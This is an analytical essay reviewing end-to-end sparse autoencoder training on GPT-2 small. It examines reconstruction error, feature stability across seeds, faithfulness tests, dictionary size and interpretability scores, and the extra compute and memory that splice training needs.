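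$$(1-s)^2\,\lVert a \rVert^2 .$$

This is 48% of the squared length for $s = 0.31$, 19% for $s = 0.56$, and less than 1% for the local SAE's $s = 0.92$.

The end-to-end SAE's error on the first token is so large that, averaged over 1,024 positions, it adds about 7,000 to the mean squared error. This is close to the squared distance between typical real activations at this site, which are 82 apart on average according to *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (82 squared is about 6,700). Braun and colleagues don't say whether their averages include the first position. If the averages do include it, the end-to-end SAE's large errors could come mostly from a single token per passage.

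### What layer normalisation hides

The model tolerates shortened vectors because each block normalises the residual stream before using it. But normalisation only makes up for the lost length at first. Suppose the activation is $(10, 0)$ and the reconstruction is $(3.1, 0)$. After normalisation the next blocks receive the same input in both passes, so they add the same output, say $(0, 5)$. The stream is then $(10, 5)$ in the clean pass and $(3.1, 5)$ in the spliced pass. These vectors are at 27° and 58° from the first axis, and normalising them doesn't remove this difference in direction.

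A shortened reconstruction gives everything computed before the splice less weight relative to what later blocks add, as Braun and colleagues also point out. End-to-end training doesn't penalize this if the predictions are still right, for instance because the SAE's directions compensate for the lost weight.

To separate length from direction, they centred every activation, scaled it to length 1 and recalculated the explained variance at each layer. Giving every vector the same length also stops the first token from dominating. The explained variance of the end-to-end SAEs improved greatly, but the curves for the three kinds of SAE kept similar relative shapes, so length accounts for much of the end-to-end SAEs' error but not all of it.

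At the splice itself, both kinds of end-to-end SAE also reproduce the activation's direction clearly worse than the local SAE does. The downstream term improves the direction before block 6 and worsens it before block 10. The comparison matched the SAEs on loss, which left the local SAE with a higher L0, and this accounts for some of its lead.

I think the normalised comparison is better evidence that end-to-end training changes the model's intermediate computation. The raw errors exaggerate the change because a vector can have a large error only because it is too short, even where this would hardly affect the next block's output.

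### Do two training runs find the same features?

If many different intermediate computations can produce the same outputs, training on the outputs alone might find a different one each time. Braun and colleagues tested this by training each kind of SAE with two random seeds, which determine both the SAE's starting weights and the text it trains on. For every feature in one run, they found the feature in the other run with the most similar direction.

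Two local SAEs had similar features, and so did two end-to-end-plus-downstream SAEs. Two end-to-end SAEs had quite different features, even though L0 and the loss were about the same in both runs.

A reader suspected this might be a harmless difference in the decoder. The KL divergence is insensitive to many directions in the activation, so two runs could have features that respond to the same tokens but whose decoder directions differ in components that don't affect the later blocks. The reader tested this with the Jaccard similarity of the tokens on which two features activate, which is the number of tokens they share divided by the number on which at least one is active. Two features that are each active on ten tokens and share five have a similarity of 5/15, or 0.33.

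The end-to-end SAEs also scored much lower than the other two kinds on this measure. Their features therefore divide up the text differently from run to run, and the decoder doesn't fully explain the difference.

The same reader found a weakness in the similarity measure. It lets several features match the same one, so four near-duplicates in one dictionary can all score highly against a single feature in the other. The result then depends on which dictionary one starts from. The reader recomputed the comparison between different kinds of SAE with one-to-one matching on the first 10,000 features, and the result was in the same direction.

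The instability is a serious problem for reading an end-to-end SAE's dictionary as a list of the model's own units, because two different dictionaries explain the output equally well and the loss provides no basis for choosing between them.

Stability is much weaker evidence that the features follow the model's computation. The local SAE is stable too, and Braun and colleagues argue that it devotes features to structure in the data that the model hardly uses. A loss that constrains every part of the activation will tend to produce similar dictionaries each time, whether or not the model uses those parts. The downstream term contains such a constraint because of the skip connection. Its features may therefore be stable because they follow the model's computation or simply because they have to reproduce most of the activation, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

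### What matching activations can prove

A sparse replacement for part of a model might produce the same effect by a different mechanism. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, calls this concern "mechanistic faithfulness". He gives the analogy of sorting algorithms, which all return the same sorted list but use different steps.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* gives an example in a toy model that computes Boolean functions, where the true computation is known. Cross-layer transcoders, whose features can each contribute to the outputs of several later layers, can rewrite a multi-step circuit as a sum of one-step circuits while still matching the toy model's behaviour.

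Splicing in a single SAE is less risky than this because all the later blocks still run as usual. If the spliced activations exactly matched the clean ones at some layer and at every position, the blocks after that layer would receive the same input and compute the same results, however the SAE had produced its output.

In practice the match is only approximate, so the guarantee no longer holds. A small difference at layer 9, like a small local error at layer 6, may lie in a direction to which the remaining blocks are very sensitive. Averaging over several layers reduces this problem, and the KL term penalizes the part of the error that reaches the output.

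The distance also doesn't measure how much the blocks' own work has changed. Take the earlier example in which the stream holds $(u, w, o)$, one block adds $2u$ to $o$, the next adds $4w$, and only $o$ affects the logits. Let there now be a fourth number that no block uses, and let the clean activation be $(1, 0, 0, 0)$. Compare an SAE that writes the final result into the stream itself with one that makes a harmless mistake in the fourth number:

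| | Result written early | Harmless mistake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAE output | $(0, 0, 2, 0)$ | $(1, 0, 0, 1.5)$ |
| After one block | $(0, 0, 2, 0)$ | $(1, 0, 2, 1.5)$ |
| After two blocks | $(0, 0, 2, 0)$ | $(1, 0, 2, 1.5)$ |
| KL divergence | 0 | 0 |
| Average squared distance after the splice | 1 | 2.25 |
| What the first block adds to $o$ | 0 instead of 2 | 2, as in the clean pass |

The downstream term is lower for the first SAE, even though that SAE makes a block's computation unnecessary and the second leaves every block's computation unchanged. An L1 penalty would penalize the first SAE more, since writing a 2 takes a stronger feature than writing a 1, but a TopK encoder has no such penalty. The downstream term does rule out large departures from the original computation, because these usually produce large differences at some intermediate point, but it doesn't rule out an SAE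 that does a little of the later blocks' computation in advance.

Even a perfect match at every layer wouldn't prove that the features are right, since a dictionary with one entry per activation would also match perfectly.

### Tests that no loss term covers

Braun and colleagues evaluate their SAEs largely on what they trained them for, so the Goodhart objection applies to the cross-entropy increase, L0 and the reconstruction errors at later layers. Their reply justifies the choice of training target, but only tests of something the SAEs weren't trained for can show whether the improvement carries over.

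They ran one such test themselves, on subject–verb agreement. The model has to prefer the right verb form in sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars have". Using 1,000 examples of each of four sentence types, they measured the logit of the correct form minus that of the wrong one. They scaled this difference so that the clean model scores 100% and a model with the residual stream ablated scores 0%. A score above 100% is also a departure from the original, because the spliced model then favors the correct form more strongly than the clean model does.

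Averaging the distance from 100% over the four sentence types (a summary that the paper doesn't give) yields the following, in percentage points:

| Before block | Matched on | Local | End-to-end | End-to-end-plus-downstream |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | loss | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | loss | 7 | 5 | 8 |
| 10 | loss | 11 | 7 | 9 |
| 2 | L0 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 6 | L0 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| 10 | L0 | 16 | 7 | 9 |

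At equal L0, the pure end-to-end SAE stays closest to the original model at all three sites. The SAE with the downstream term does no better than the local SAE before block 2 and worse before block 6, even though its loss increase on ordinary text there is only about half the local SAE's. Most of its deviation before block 6 comes from sentences with a phrase between subject and verb, where it reaches 79%. Four sentence types are too few to rank the methods, and Braun and colleagues call the results inconclusive. But the results show that the large advantage on web text doesn't necessarily carry over to a narrow task.

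Outside researchers ran a harsher test on the published SAEs. Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, took 40 cities whose country and continent the model knows when its prompt contains five worked examples. They replaced the activation at the city's token with its reconstruction and counted how many answers remained correct, on two sets of prompts:

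| SAE | Before block 2 | Before block 6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's TopK SAE | 95%, 95% | 88%, 90% |
| Bloom's local SAE | 56%, 47% | 77%, 86% |
| End-to-end | 67%, 35% | 83%, 61% |
| End-to-end-plus-downstream | 1%, 0% | 84%, 76% |

Before block 6, the SAE with the downstream term preserves the facts about as well as Bloom's SAE, although its squared error is about two and a half times as large. Chaudhary and Geiger call this "weak evidence" that the end-to-end objective helps preserve capabilities. OpenAI's SAE, which has a TopK encoder and was trained on local error, did best at both sites.

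The 1% and 0% before block 2 are hard to reconcile with the results on web text, where this kind of SAE increased the loss by only 0.015 at the same site. An average over web text could hide the complete loss of one narrow ability, or the evaluation could be faulty. Chaudhary and Geiger don't investigate the cause. At least one other result in their tables is odd. On one set of prompts, the two end-to-end SAEs have the same pair of squared errors at both sites, in swapped columns. I wouldn't rely much on the 0% until someone has reproduced it.

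They also tried to change a city's country without changing its continent, or its continent without changing its country, by setting selected features to their values for another city. Both end-to-end SAEs scored around 40% to 44% before block 6, compared with 72% to 73% for the model's neurons. So preserving the outputs didn't make the features better than neurons for changing one of these facts without the other.

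*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* finds no advantage for individual features either. The experiment pushes activations before block 6 along the direction of a random feature that is inactive in the passage, and measures how much the predictions change. Among SAEs with an L0 of about 30, the end-to-end features had the smallest effect. Features from the SAE with the downstream term had less effect than local features for short pushes, but the gap shrank as the pushes got longer.

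This result may be surprising, since the training aims at functionally important features. The paper suggests that end-to-end features are spread more evenly over all directions, including many to which the model is less sensitive. Equal L0 may not be a fair basis for comparison, because an end-to-end SAE explains more of the model's performance with the same number of active features. The test also uses inactive features, which weren't needed in that passage, so it doesn't directly measure what a feature does when active.

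### Larger models

The evidence that the downstream term keeps later activations close to their original values comes from three sites in GPT-2 small, and nobody seems to have published a replication on a larger model. Studies of larger models have tested related objectives, but those objectives don't compare later activations.

*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses end-to-end SAEs as a baseline, with a TopK encoder and KL divergence as the only training loss. Karvonen comes closest to a replication. He used his KL-plus-local loss to train TopK SAEs with about 65,000 features on Google's Gemma-2-2B and a smaller SAE on Pythia-160M.

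His results support part of the original finding. Adding the KL divergence to the local error generally lowered the cross-entropy increase, so the benefit of an output term isn't limited to GPT-2 small or to ReLU encoders. With 160 active features, however, SAEs trained only on local error did as well as or slightly better than those trained on both terms from the start. Braun and colleagues had found a large advantage for the output term at comparable L0 values. The two experiments used different encoders, language models and losses, so it isn't clear which difference explains the discrepancy.

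Karvonen also compared the combined loss with the KL divergence alone when fine-tuning an SAE on Gemma-2-2B. The loss on held-out text was practically the same, but the local error was much larger with the KL divergence alone. As in the comparison between the two end-to-end kinds in GPT-2 small, an extra loss term, here the local error, can keep the activations closer to the originals with little effect on the outputs.

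SAEs that used the combined loss from the start had about the same cross-entropy as SAEs that trained mostly on local error, but their features again differed. The combined-loss SAEs scored notably lower on several SAEBench tests, including the one that measures whether an intervention can change one fact about a city without changing another. Karvonen suspects that the scores were lower partly because the training text wasn't shuffled. He also thinks the combined-loss SAEs may be more faithful to the model's computation, and that the real units of that computation may be more entangled than the tests allow for.

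## Which features does the loss select, and are they easier to interpret?

Two SAEs can preserve a model's predictions about equally well with very different dictionaries. The simplest difference to measure is size. Braun and colleagues start every SAE with 46,080 features and count a feature as alive if it activates at least once on 500,000 tokens of training text. For the SAEs whose loss and L0 the previous section compared, the numbers of alive features are:

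| Before block | Matched on | Local | End-to-end | End-to-end-plus-downstream |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | loss | 41,000 | 22,000 | 18,000 |
| 6 | loss | 26,000 | 22,000 | 15,000 |
| 10 | loss | 33,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| 2 | L0 | 18,000 | 20,000 | 15,000 |
| 6 | L0 | 21,000 | 25,000 | 15,000 |
| 10 | L0 | 28,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 |

A smaller dictionary is useful because there are fewer features to explain and methods that use them need less computation. At a similar loss increase, the local SAE has the most alive features at all three sites. At a similar L0, it has slightly fewer than the pure end-to-end SAE before blocks 2 and 6, but it damages the predictions more than twice as much.

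The SAE with the downstream term has the smallest dictionary before blocks 2 and 6, whichever way one matches the SAEs. Before block 10, where that term has the least influence on training, its dictionary is as large as the pure end-to-end SAE's. A commenter on Apollo Research's summary of the paper found it odd that adding a constraint reduces the number of features needed for a given loss. The commenter's possible explanation, which nobody has tested, is that KL divergence alone is hard to train on and the later activations give the SAE useful guidance.

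### The count also depends on the optimiser

Braun and colleagues noticed that SAEs with larger gradients during training ended up with fewer alive features. Before block 6, the average gradient norm was 0.12 for the local SAE, which had the most alive features, 0.59 for the end-to-end SAE, and 3.27 for the SAE with the downstream term, which had the fewest. So perhaps the downstream term kills more features during training, whatever they represent.

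Braun and colleagues varied the learning rate and found that, above their default of 0.0005, all three kinds of SAE needed fewer alive features for the same loss increase. Higher rates (up to a limit) also gave a better trade-off between L0 and loss in very sparse SAEs, but a similar or worse one in denser SAEs. They kept the default because higher rates could make L0 climb steadily after its initial fall.

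A feature that never activates gets no gradient, so it normally stays dead. Some training methods restart such features, but Braun and colleagues avoided this because they didn't know how restarting would change which features the SAE finds. Without restarts, a large step early in training can remove a feature permanently.

A larger gradient doesn't have the same effect as a higher learning rate here, however, because Braun and colleagues use the Adam optimiser, which divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size. Multiplying the whole loss by ten therefore leaves the steps almost unchanged, so the correlation with gradient norm is weak evidence that the downstream term shrinks the dictionary by making the steps larger. The learning-rate experiment is better evidence that the loss function doesn't determine the count by itself.

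Larger initial dictionaries also left more features alive in all three kinds of SAE. In preliminary runs on TinyStories-1M, a dictionary five times as wide as the activation, instead of sixty times, still gave a good trade-off between L0 and loss, with fewer alive features. So the local SAE's 26,000 features are more than it needs to reach its loss, and a differently tuned local SAE might have a much smaller dictionary.

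Raising the learning rate reduced the count more in the two end-to-end SAEs than in the local SAE, so tuning all three might widen the gap. The order in the table probably holds, but a figure such as 15,000 shouldn't be read as the number of features the model uses before block 6.

### Are neighbouring directions split features?

One reason for a larger dictionary could be feature splitting. To check for it, Braun and colleagues take each feature's decoder direction, compute its cosine similarity to the most similar other direction in the same dictionary, and average over all features. Split features tend to point in similar directions, so more splitting should give a higher average.

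The earlier toy dictionary shows how the test works. Its three directions are 120° apart, so every feature's nearest neighbour has a cosine of −0.5. Adding the fourth direction, along $(1.5, 0.866)$, splits feature 1. Features 1 and 4 are now each other's nearest neighbours, with a cosine of 0.87, and the average nearest-neighbour cosine rises from −0.5 to 0.31.

Among SAEs placed before block 6 with a similar loss increase, the local SAE's average was 0.166 higher than the pure end-to-end SAE's (95% confidence interval 0.163 to 0.168) and 0.04 higher than that of the SAE trained with the downstream term (0.037 to 0.043). On this measure, the downstream SAE is much closer to the local SAE than to the pure end-to-end one, even though it has the smallest dictionary of the three.

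A larger dictionary has closer neighbours by chance alone, but this effect is small. For $N$ random directions in 768 dimensions, the nearest neighbour has a cosine of roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln N}{768}},$$

which is 0.163 for 26,000 directions and 0.158 for 15,000. (This estimate isn't in the paper.) Chance would therefore explain about 0.005 of the 0.04. Braun and colleagues also conclude, from SAEs with many different sparsity settings, that the number of alive features doesn't explain the difference.

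In those same runs, the average similarity within each kind of SAE went up as the number of alive features went down. Braun and colleagues describe this as a sign of less splitting, but in this test a higher similarity is a sign of more splitting. They suggest that the similarity may depend mainly on L0 or on the loss increase. If so, the comparison before block 6 is partly a comparison of L0, which was almost twice as high for the local SAE.

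Two directions can also be similar without being fragments of one feature. If two features represent unrelated things but each has a cosine of −0.5 with a third direction, and their remaining components are perpendicular, their cosine with each other is 0.25, well above the chance level. The local SAE before block 10 has a large group of features that share a component in this way.

Comparing feature directions between dictionaries gives a similar result. Most end-to-end features have no close counterpart in the local SAE. With the downstream term, many features do have one, but the distribution of similarities has two peaks, and a sizeable group of directions is still very different from anything in the local dictionary. The downstream term therefore does more than select a subset of the local SAE's features.

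### Features for the word "by"

To see what the differing features respond to, Braun and colleagues used UMAP, a method that arranges high-dimensional vectors in a plane so that similar ones tend to lie close together. They plotted the features of the local SAE and of the downstream variant together, picked out regions that looked interesting, and read the text on which the features there activate. Before block 6, the regions were:

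| What the features respond to | Local | End-to-end-plus-downstream |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens late in the passage | 91 | 18 |
| Markers between documents, and some line breaks | 2 | 48 |
| "By" and "from" | 31 | 20 |
| "At" | 19 | 11 |
| Places where a new idea starts, such as after a full stop | 67 | 3 |
| Mostly the same as the row above | 8 | 19 |
| Various specific words and phrases | 71 | 41 |

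In the "by" region, the local SAE has separate features for phrases such as "led by", "stop by", "killed by", "Posted by" and "step-by-step". Each of the downstream variant's features responds to "by" or "from" in a broad range of contexts. Braun and colleagues say this potentially suggests more feature splitting in the local SAE.

The breadth of the features is better evidence for this than their number. The local SAE has 31 features in the region and the downstream variant has 20, but the local dictionary is 1.7 times as large, so these are nearly the same share of all alive features (0.12% and 0.13%).

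It is also unclear whether the narrow features are a defect. The text that follows "killed by" is quite different from the text that follows "step-by-", so distinguishing the two phrases helps the model predict the next token. An SAE can represent the distinction with one feature for each phrase, or with a broad "by" feature plus other features for the rest of the context. The second option needs fewer features in the dictionary but more active features per token. The downstream variant has fewer active features per token overall, so it might have lost some of these distinctions rather than representing them with combinations of features. The "by" features alone are not enough to tell which happened.

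The sentence-start features are a clearer case. One local feature activates on full stops and line breaks in technical text and raises the probability of "Additionally" and "However". Another activates on full stops in baking recipes and raises the probability of "Then" and "Afterwards". The local SAE has 67 features in the region containing these, and the downstream variant has 3. Braun and colleagues could hardly tell these features apart from those in the neighbouring region, but the local SAE still has more when both regions are counted, with 75 features to the downstream variant's 22.

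But some regions show the opposite pattern. The downstream variant has 48 features around the markers between documents, while the local SAE has only 2. The downstream variant's features for specific words and phrases may also be narrower than the corresponding local ones. So the downstream term doesn't make features broader everywhere. It seems to move capacity between parts of the text, but someone chose these regions because they looked different, so we can't use them to estimate how common this is.

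### The 593 features before block 10

In the most extreme region, which is in the plot for block 10, the local SAE has 593 features and the downstream variant has 2. Some of the 593 features are interpretable individually. They share no obvious theme, but they all point partly away from the first principal component of the activations. This component nearly coincides with the direction of the very large activations at the first token of each passage, and activations at the markers between documents also have unusually large values along it.

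The local SAE preserves this component, but the downstream variant reproduces it poorly after the first position. When Braun and colleagues replaced the component at those positions with values from later positions in another passage, without any SAE, the KL divergence was only 0.01. For comparison, splicing in either SAE at this site raises the cross-entropy by 0.12 to 0.14.

This is good evidence that the local SAE reproduces something that hardly matters. The 593 features probably help the SAE reproduce it. Features can only have positive activations, so the SAE can lower its output along a direction only by activating features that point away from it.

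Braun and colleagues conclude only that the component's *exact value* is mostly irrelevant, which leaves open whether the model uses the direction. Suppose the component is usually between 48 and 52 at the later positions, and around 3,000 at the first. The experiment then replaces one value near 50 with another. A small KL divergence shows that a difference of two or three units barely affects the model's output, but the output might still change a lot if the value were 0 or 3,000. The downstream variant's low correlation is also compatible with the later blocks using the approximate value, because a reconstruction can have the right average level and still get the small variations wrong.

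The experiment also tests only the component, not the features themselves. Each of the 593 features points only partly along the component and may carry other information in the rest of its direction. Showing that the features are unimportant would require removing them from the local SAE's reconstruction and measuring the damage, and the paper reports no such test. They also make up only about 7% of the 8,000 extra features in the local SAE's dictionary before block 10.

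Braun and colleagues tested the importance of features more directly on subject–verb agreement. Using SAEs before block 6 with similar L0, they ranked features by how much replacing each one's activation with its average changed the model's preference for the correct verb form. They then kept the top $k$ features and replaced the rest with their averages. The pure end-to-end SAE needed fewer features to restore the preference than the local SAE and the downstream variant, which needed about the same number as each other. On this task, training on the output alone concentrated the relevant information in fewer features, and adding the downstream term undid most of that advantage.

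### Automated interpretability scores

Reading features by hand is slow and depends on the reader, so Braun and colleagues also used language models as judges. GPT-4 Turbo wrote an explanation of each feature based on the five passages that activated it most strongly. GPT-3.5 Turbo then used the explanation to predict the feature's activations on 20 other strongly activating passages. Features scored higher when the predictions were closer to the actual activations. Braun and colleagues scored about 200 randomly chosen features from each SAE.

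The table gives the average score of the downstream variant minus that of the local SAE, so a positive number favours the downstream variant:

| Before block | Matched on | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | L0 | −0.01 | −0.07 to 0.04 |
| 6 | L0 | −0.01 | −0.07 to 0.05 |
| 10 | L0 | 0.03 | −0.03 to 0.08 |
| 2 | loss | 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.13 |
| 6 | loss | 0.10 | 0.05 to 0.16 |
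| 10 | loss | 0.02 | −0.03 to 0.08 |

At similar L0 there is no detectable difference. At a similar loss increase, the downstream variant scores higher before blocks 2 and 6, with p-values of 0.0057 and 0.00044. Both stay below 0.05 when multiplied by six to correct for the six comparisons.

Before block 6, the downstream variant is the *same SAE* in both comparisons, with an L0 of 36.8. Only the local SAE changes, from an L0 of 42.8 to one of 69.4. The difference of 0.10 therefore appears because the denser local SAE scores worse, and not because the downstream variant scores better. This agrees with the finding of Karvonen and colleagues in SAEBench that a lower L0 often makes features easier for people to interpret. (It isn't the whole explanation, because before block 10 the local SAE's L0 more than doubles between the two comparisons and the difference barely moves.)

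Whether to match SAEs on loss or on L0 depends on the question. Matching on loss is right for finding the most readable SAE that does a tolerable amount of damage to the predictions, and it favors the downstream variant. Matching on L0 is right for testing whether the downstream loss selects features that are more readable in themselves, and it shows no noticeable improvement. The downstream variant is still better overall, because at similar L0 it is about as readable and does much less damage. In a presentation in October 2024, Braun and colleagues made the more modest claim that the two kinds are about equally interpretable.

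However, the judge sees only passages that strongly activate the feature, so the scores don't show whether the feature also activates weakly on unrelated text or fails to activate where the explanation says it should. SAEBench's version is stricter because it mixes in random passages and has the judge identify which ones activate the feature. The paper also compares only the local SAE and the downstream variant, not the pure end-to-end SAE, whose features differ most from the local ones.

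### Lower scores on SAEBench

Automated interpretability concerns one feature at a time. SAEBench also tests whether an SAE keeps different concepts in different features, and here the results for a related training method are worse. As mentioned earlier, the SAEs that Karvonen trained on KL divergence plus local error throughout had about the same cross-entropy as his locally trained ones. Because the encoders were TopK, L0 was the same too, so neither kind of matching favours one side. The combined-loss SAEs scored notably lower on four measures:

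- RAVEL copies selected feature values from one entity to another, say from Tokyo to Paris, and checks that the model changes its answer about one attribute (Paris is now in Japan) but not about others (people there still speak French).
- Feature absorption measures how far a general feature, such as "starts with S", fails to activate on certain words because narrower features have taken over its role there.
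- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) trains a classifier for each of several classes, sets the features most relevant to one class to zero, and checks that only the classifier for that class gets worse.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) takes a classifier that has learned a misleading cue, such as gender when it should detect profession, and measures how much it improves when a few features related to the cue are set to zero.

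Absorption is the least intuitive of these measures. Suppose that on the word "snake", the general feature contributes 1 to the direction that represents "starts with S", and a feature for snakes contributes 3. The absorption score for that word is $3/(3+1) = 0.75$. SAEBench reports one minus the average score, so higher is better on all four.

Karvonen first suspects the unshuffled training text. Each update in these runs used a single passage of 1,024 tokens, whose activations resemble one another, while the SAEs in SAEBench were trained on batches of 2,048 activations drawn at random from a pool of 250,000. An update based only on a recipe, for example, might push the features towards patterns specific to recipes.

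But unshuffled data doesn't easily explain the gap, because Karvonen gave all the SAEs in this comparison the same data in the same order, including those trained only on local error. It could cause the gap only if it harms training on KL divergence more than it harms local training.

He also tested the effect of batch size. More passages per update should make the activations in a batch more varied, which should reduce any harm from correlated data. Going from 2 to 32 passages changed the SAEBench scores only slightly. However, these were short fine-tuning runs of 25 million tokens, starting from SAEs that had already trained on shuffled activations. Correlated batches might matter more when the features are still forming, and he leaves testing this to future work.

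His other explanation is that the benchmark may favor tidy features over faithful ones, if the model's real units are entangled. This has some support, because TPP, SCR and absorption are all computed without running the later blocks. TPP and SCR need only the SAE and stored activations, and absorption also uses a classifier applied to the activation itself. A linear classifier can pick up information that the later blocks never use, so an SAE that represents this information less neatly can score lower even if it describes the model's computation just as well.

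RAVEL, by contrast, puts the changed activation back into the model and measures the effect on its predictions. The combined-loss SAEs scored lower there as well. Karvonen and colleagues also report a RAVEL score of 0.87 for a supervised method that learns its own directions for the attributes. So one can change a city's country in the model's activations without changing its language, at least with directions learned for that purpose. This makes entanglement in the model itself a less likely explanation for the lower RAVEL scores, though it doesn't show that the model uses those separate directions as its units of computation.

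Karvonen and colleagues didn't use the downstream reconstruction loss, so their results don't test it, and there seem to be no published SAEBench results for SAEs trained with it. Running the benchmark on Braun and colleagues' SAEs wouldn't be conclusive, because those were trained on GPT-2 small. Karvonen and colleagues found that the measures based on labelled concepts behave quite differently on Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, than on larger models, probably because small models represent those concepts less well. The closest available evidence is Chaudhary and Geiger's test on cities, where both kinds of end-to-end SAE did worse than the model's own neurons.

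If someone trains such SAEs on a larger model, the choice of matching will matter again, probably in the opposite direction. RAVEL, TPP and absorption scores all tend to improve as L0 rises, so an SAE that reaches the same loss with half as many active features would be at a disadvantage on these measures, although the same sparsity helped in the automated interpretability scores.

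## How much more computation does the training take?

At every training step, splice training runs more of the language model than local training does. Counting the blocks that have to run gives a rough idea of how much more. (This count is elementary arithmetic and doesn't come from Braun and colleagues, who report only training times.)

### Counting the passes

In a model with $L$ blocks and an SAE just before block $l$, local training needs only the activation at the SAE, so the model can stop after $l$ blocks. Splice training needs a clean pass through all $L$ blocks, because the loss uses the clean model's later activations and its output. It then needs a spliced forward pass and a backward pass through the $L - l$ blocks above the SAE.

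The backward pass is cheaper here than in ordinary training. When a layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, backpropagation normally does two multiplications of the same size, one for the gradient of the input and one for the gradient of the weights. The model's weights are frozen, so only the first is necessary, and the backward pass costs about as much as a forward pass. (Attention also multiplies activations by each other, which still takes two, but this is a small part of the work at GPT-2's context length.) Splice training therefore costs

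$$L + 2(L - l) = 3L - 2l$$

block passes per token, compared with $l$ for local training. For the 12 blocks of GPT-2 small:

| SAE before block | Local | Clean pass | Spliced pass | Backward pass | Splice training in total | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 12 | 10 | 10 | 32 | 16 |
| 6 | 6 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 | 4 |
| 10 | 10 | 12 | 2 | 2 | 16 | 1.6 |

The ratio is so high before block 2 mainly because local training takes so little computation there. Splice training takes only twice as much computation before block 2 as before block 10.

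### The measured times

Braun and colleagues timed their training runs on a single NVIDIA A100, a data-centre GPU. Each run used the same 400,000 passages:

| SAE before block | Local | End-to-end | End-to-end-plus-downstream | Last column relative to local |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 3 h 45 min | 12 h 24 min | 12 h 30 min | 3.3 |
| 6 | 4 h 45 min | 11 h 20 min | 11 h 24 min | 2.4 |
| 10 | 5 h 19 min | 10 h 12 min | 10 h 20 min | 1.9 |

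They summarise this as 2 to 3.5 times the runtime, and in their October 2024 presentation as 2.5 times. As the count predicts, local training gets slower with depth and splice training gets faster. But the ratios vary much less than the predicted 16, 4 and 1.6, because the count leaves out the SAE itself and the unembedding.

The SAE is large compared with the model. A block of GPT-2 small has about $12d^2$ weights, where $d$ is 768, and each weight is used in one multiplication per token. The dictionary is 60 times as wide as the activation, so the encoder and the decoder have $60d^2$ weights each, as many as five blocks. Running the SAE forwards therefore takes as much computation as 10 block passes, where a block pass is one forward pass through one block. Training it takes another 10 for the gradients of its two matrices and 5 for the gradients of the feature activations. Every run needs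 these 25 block passes per token, whichever loss it uses. In local training before block 2, the language model accounts for only 2 of the 27 block passes.

The unembedding has one row of 768 numbers for each of 50,257 tokens, which is as many weights as about 5.5 blocks. Local training never uses it. Splice training uses it in the clean pass, the spliced pass and the backward pass, which adds about 16 block passes. With $s$ for the cost of the SAE and $u$ for one use of the unembedding, the ratio becomes

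$$\frac{3L - 2l + 3u + s}{l + s},$$

which gives 2.7, 2.1 and 1.6 for the three sites.

The measured ratios are still 14% to 22% higher. Part of the reason may be the softmax and the KL divergence, which take few multiplications but have to read and write 50,257 numbers at every position. Braun and colleagues don't break the time down further, so this is a guess.

### The downstream term is almost free

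Adding the downstream term to end-to-end training added 6, 4 and 8 minutes at the three sites, or about 1% of the total time. End-to-end training already runs both passes and backpropagates through the later blocks, so the term only requires storing some vectors from each pass, subtracting them and squaring the result. At the site before block 6, this involves five vectors of 768 numbers per token and takes a few thousand operations, compared with about 7 million multiplications for a single block.

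The extra time doesn't grow with the number of positions compared. The run before block 10, which compares one position, took 8 minutes longer, while the run before block 2, which compares nine, took 6 longer. Ordinary variation between runs could explain most of these differences.

So saving computation is no reason to leave out the downstream term when training on the KL divergence. But by the count, training an SAE on the downstream term alone would save about 30% before block 6, because it wouldn't need the unembedding or the last block.

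### What a local run can reuse

The training times are for one local run and one splice run, both of which run the language model during training. A local run can avoid much of that computation, because the activations it trains on never change. Researchers can compute them once, save them and train any number of SAEs on them.

In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an extreme case with a small dataset, a pass of about 40 seconds on an A100 produced 210,000 activations, and all later SAE training ran on smaller, cheaper A10G GPUs. *SPARC* (2025) stores the activations of three image and text encoders, then trains an SAE with 8,192 features on them for 50 rounds through the data. This training took less than 25 minutes on one H100 GPU, which is little computation compared with producing the activations. A splice run of 50 rounds would have to run the later layers on the whole dataset 50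 times.

Saved activations take up a lot of disk space. About 240 million activations of 768 numbers each take up 723 GB, according to the documentation of saev, a library for training SAEs on vision models. At the same precision, activations for the 410 million tokens used by Braun and colleagues would take up about 1.3 TB for one site in a small model.

A buffer in memory avoids most of this. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* runs the model on a stream of documents, collects the activations of 1,000,000 tokens and shuffles them before drawing training batches. At GPT-2 small's width, such a buffer takes about 3 GB. The paper also trains the SAEs for all layers of a model at once, so each forward pass supplies activations for all of them.

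Splice training can't work this way, because each update to the SAE's weights changes the reconstructions, and the later blocks have to process them again. One could still store the results of the clean pass. For an SAE before block 6, these are the activation at the splice, the five later activations in the downstream term, and the final residual vector, from which the unembedding can recompute the probabilities. Storing these seven vectors per token would take almost 9 TB for the same text and would avoid only the clean pass, which accounts for 12 of the 24 block passes.

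Because of attention, one can also shuffle only whole passages, not single tokens. This adds no computation per step, but it can make each step less useful. Karvonen cites work by Lieberum and colleagues on Google's Gemma models as evidence that shuffled activations give better SAEs, and *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* shuffles them to avoid unstable training.

### Memory

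In local training, the language model can discard each block's intermediate results as soon as the next block has run. Splice training has to keep many of these results for all blocks above the SAE, because backpropagation needs them. Freezing the language model's weights saves a little memory, because a matrix's inputs are needed only to compute that matrix's gradient. But the gradients of attention, layer normalisation and the MLP's nonlinear function still depend on stored values.

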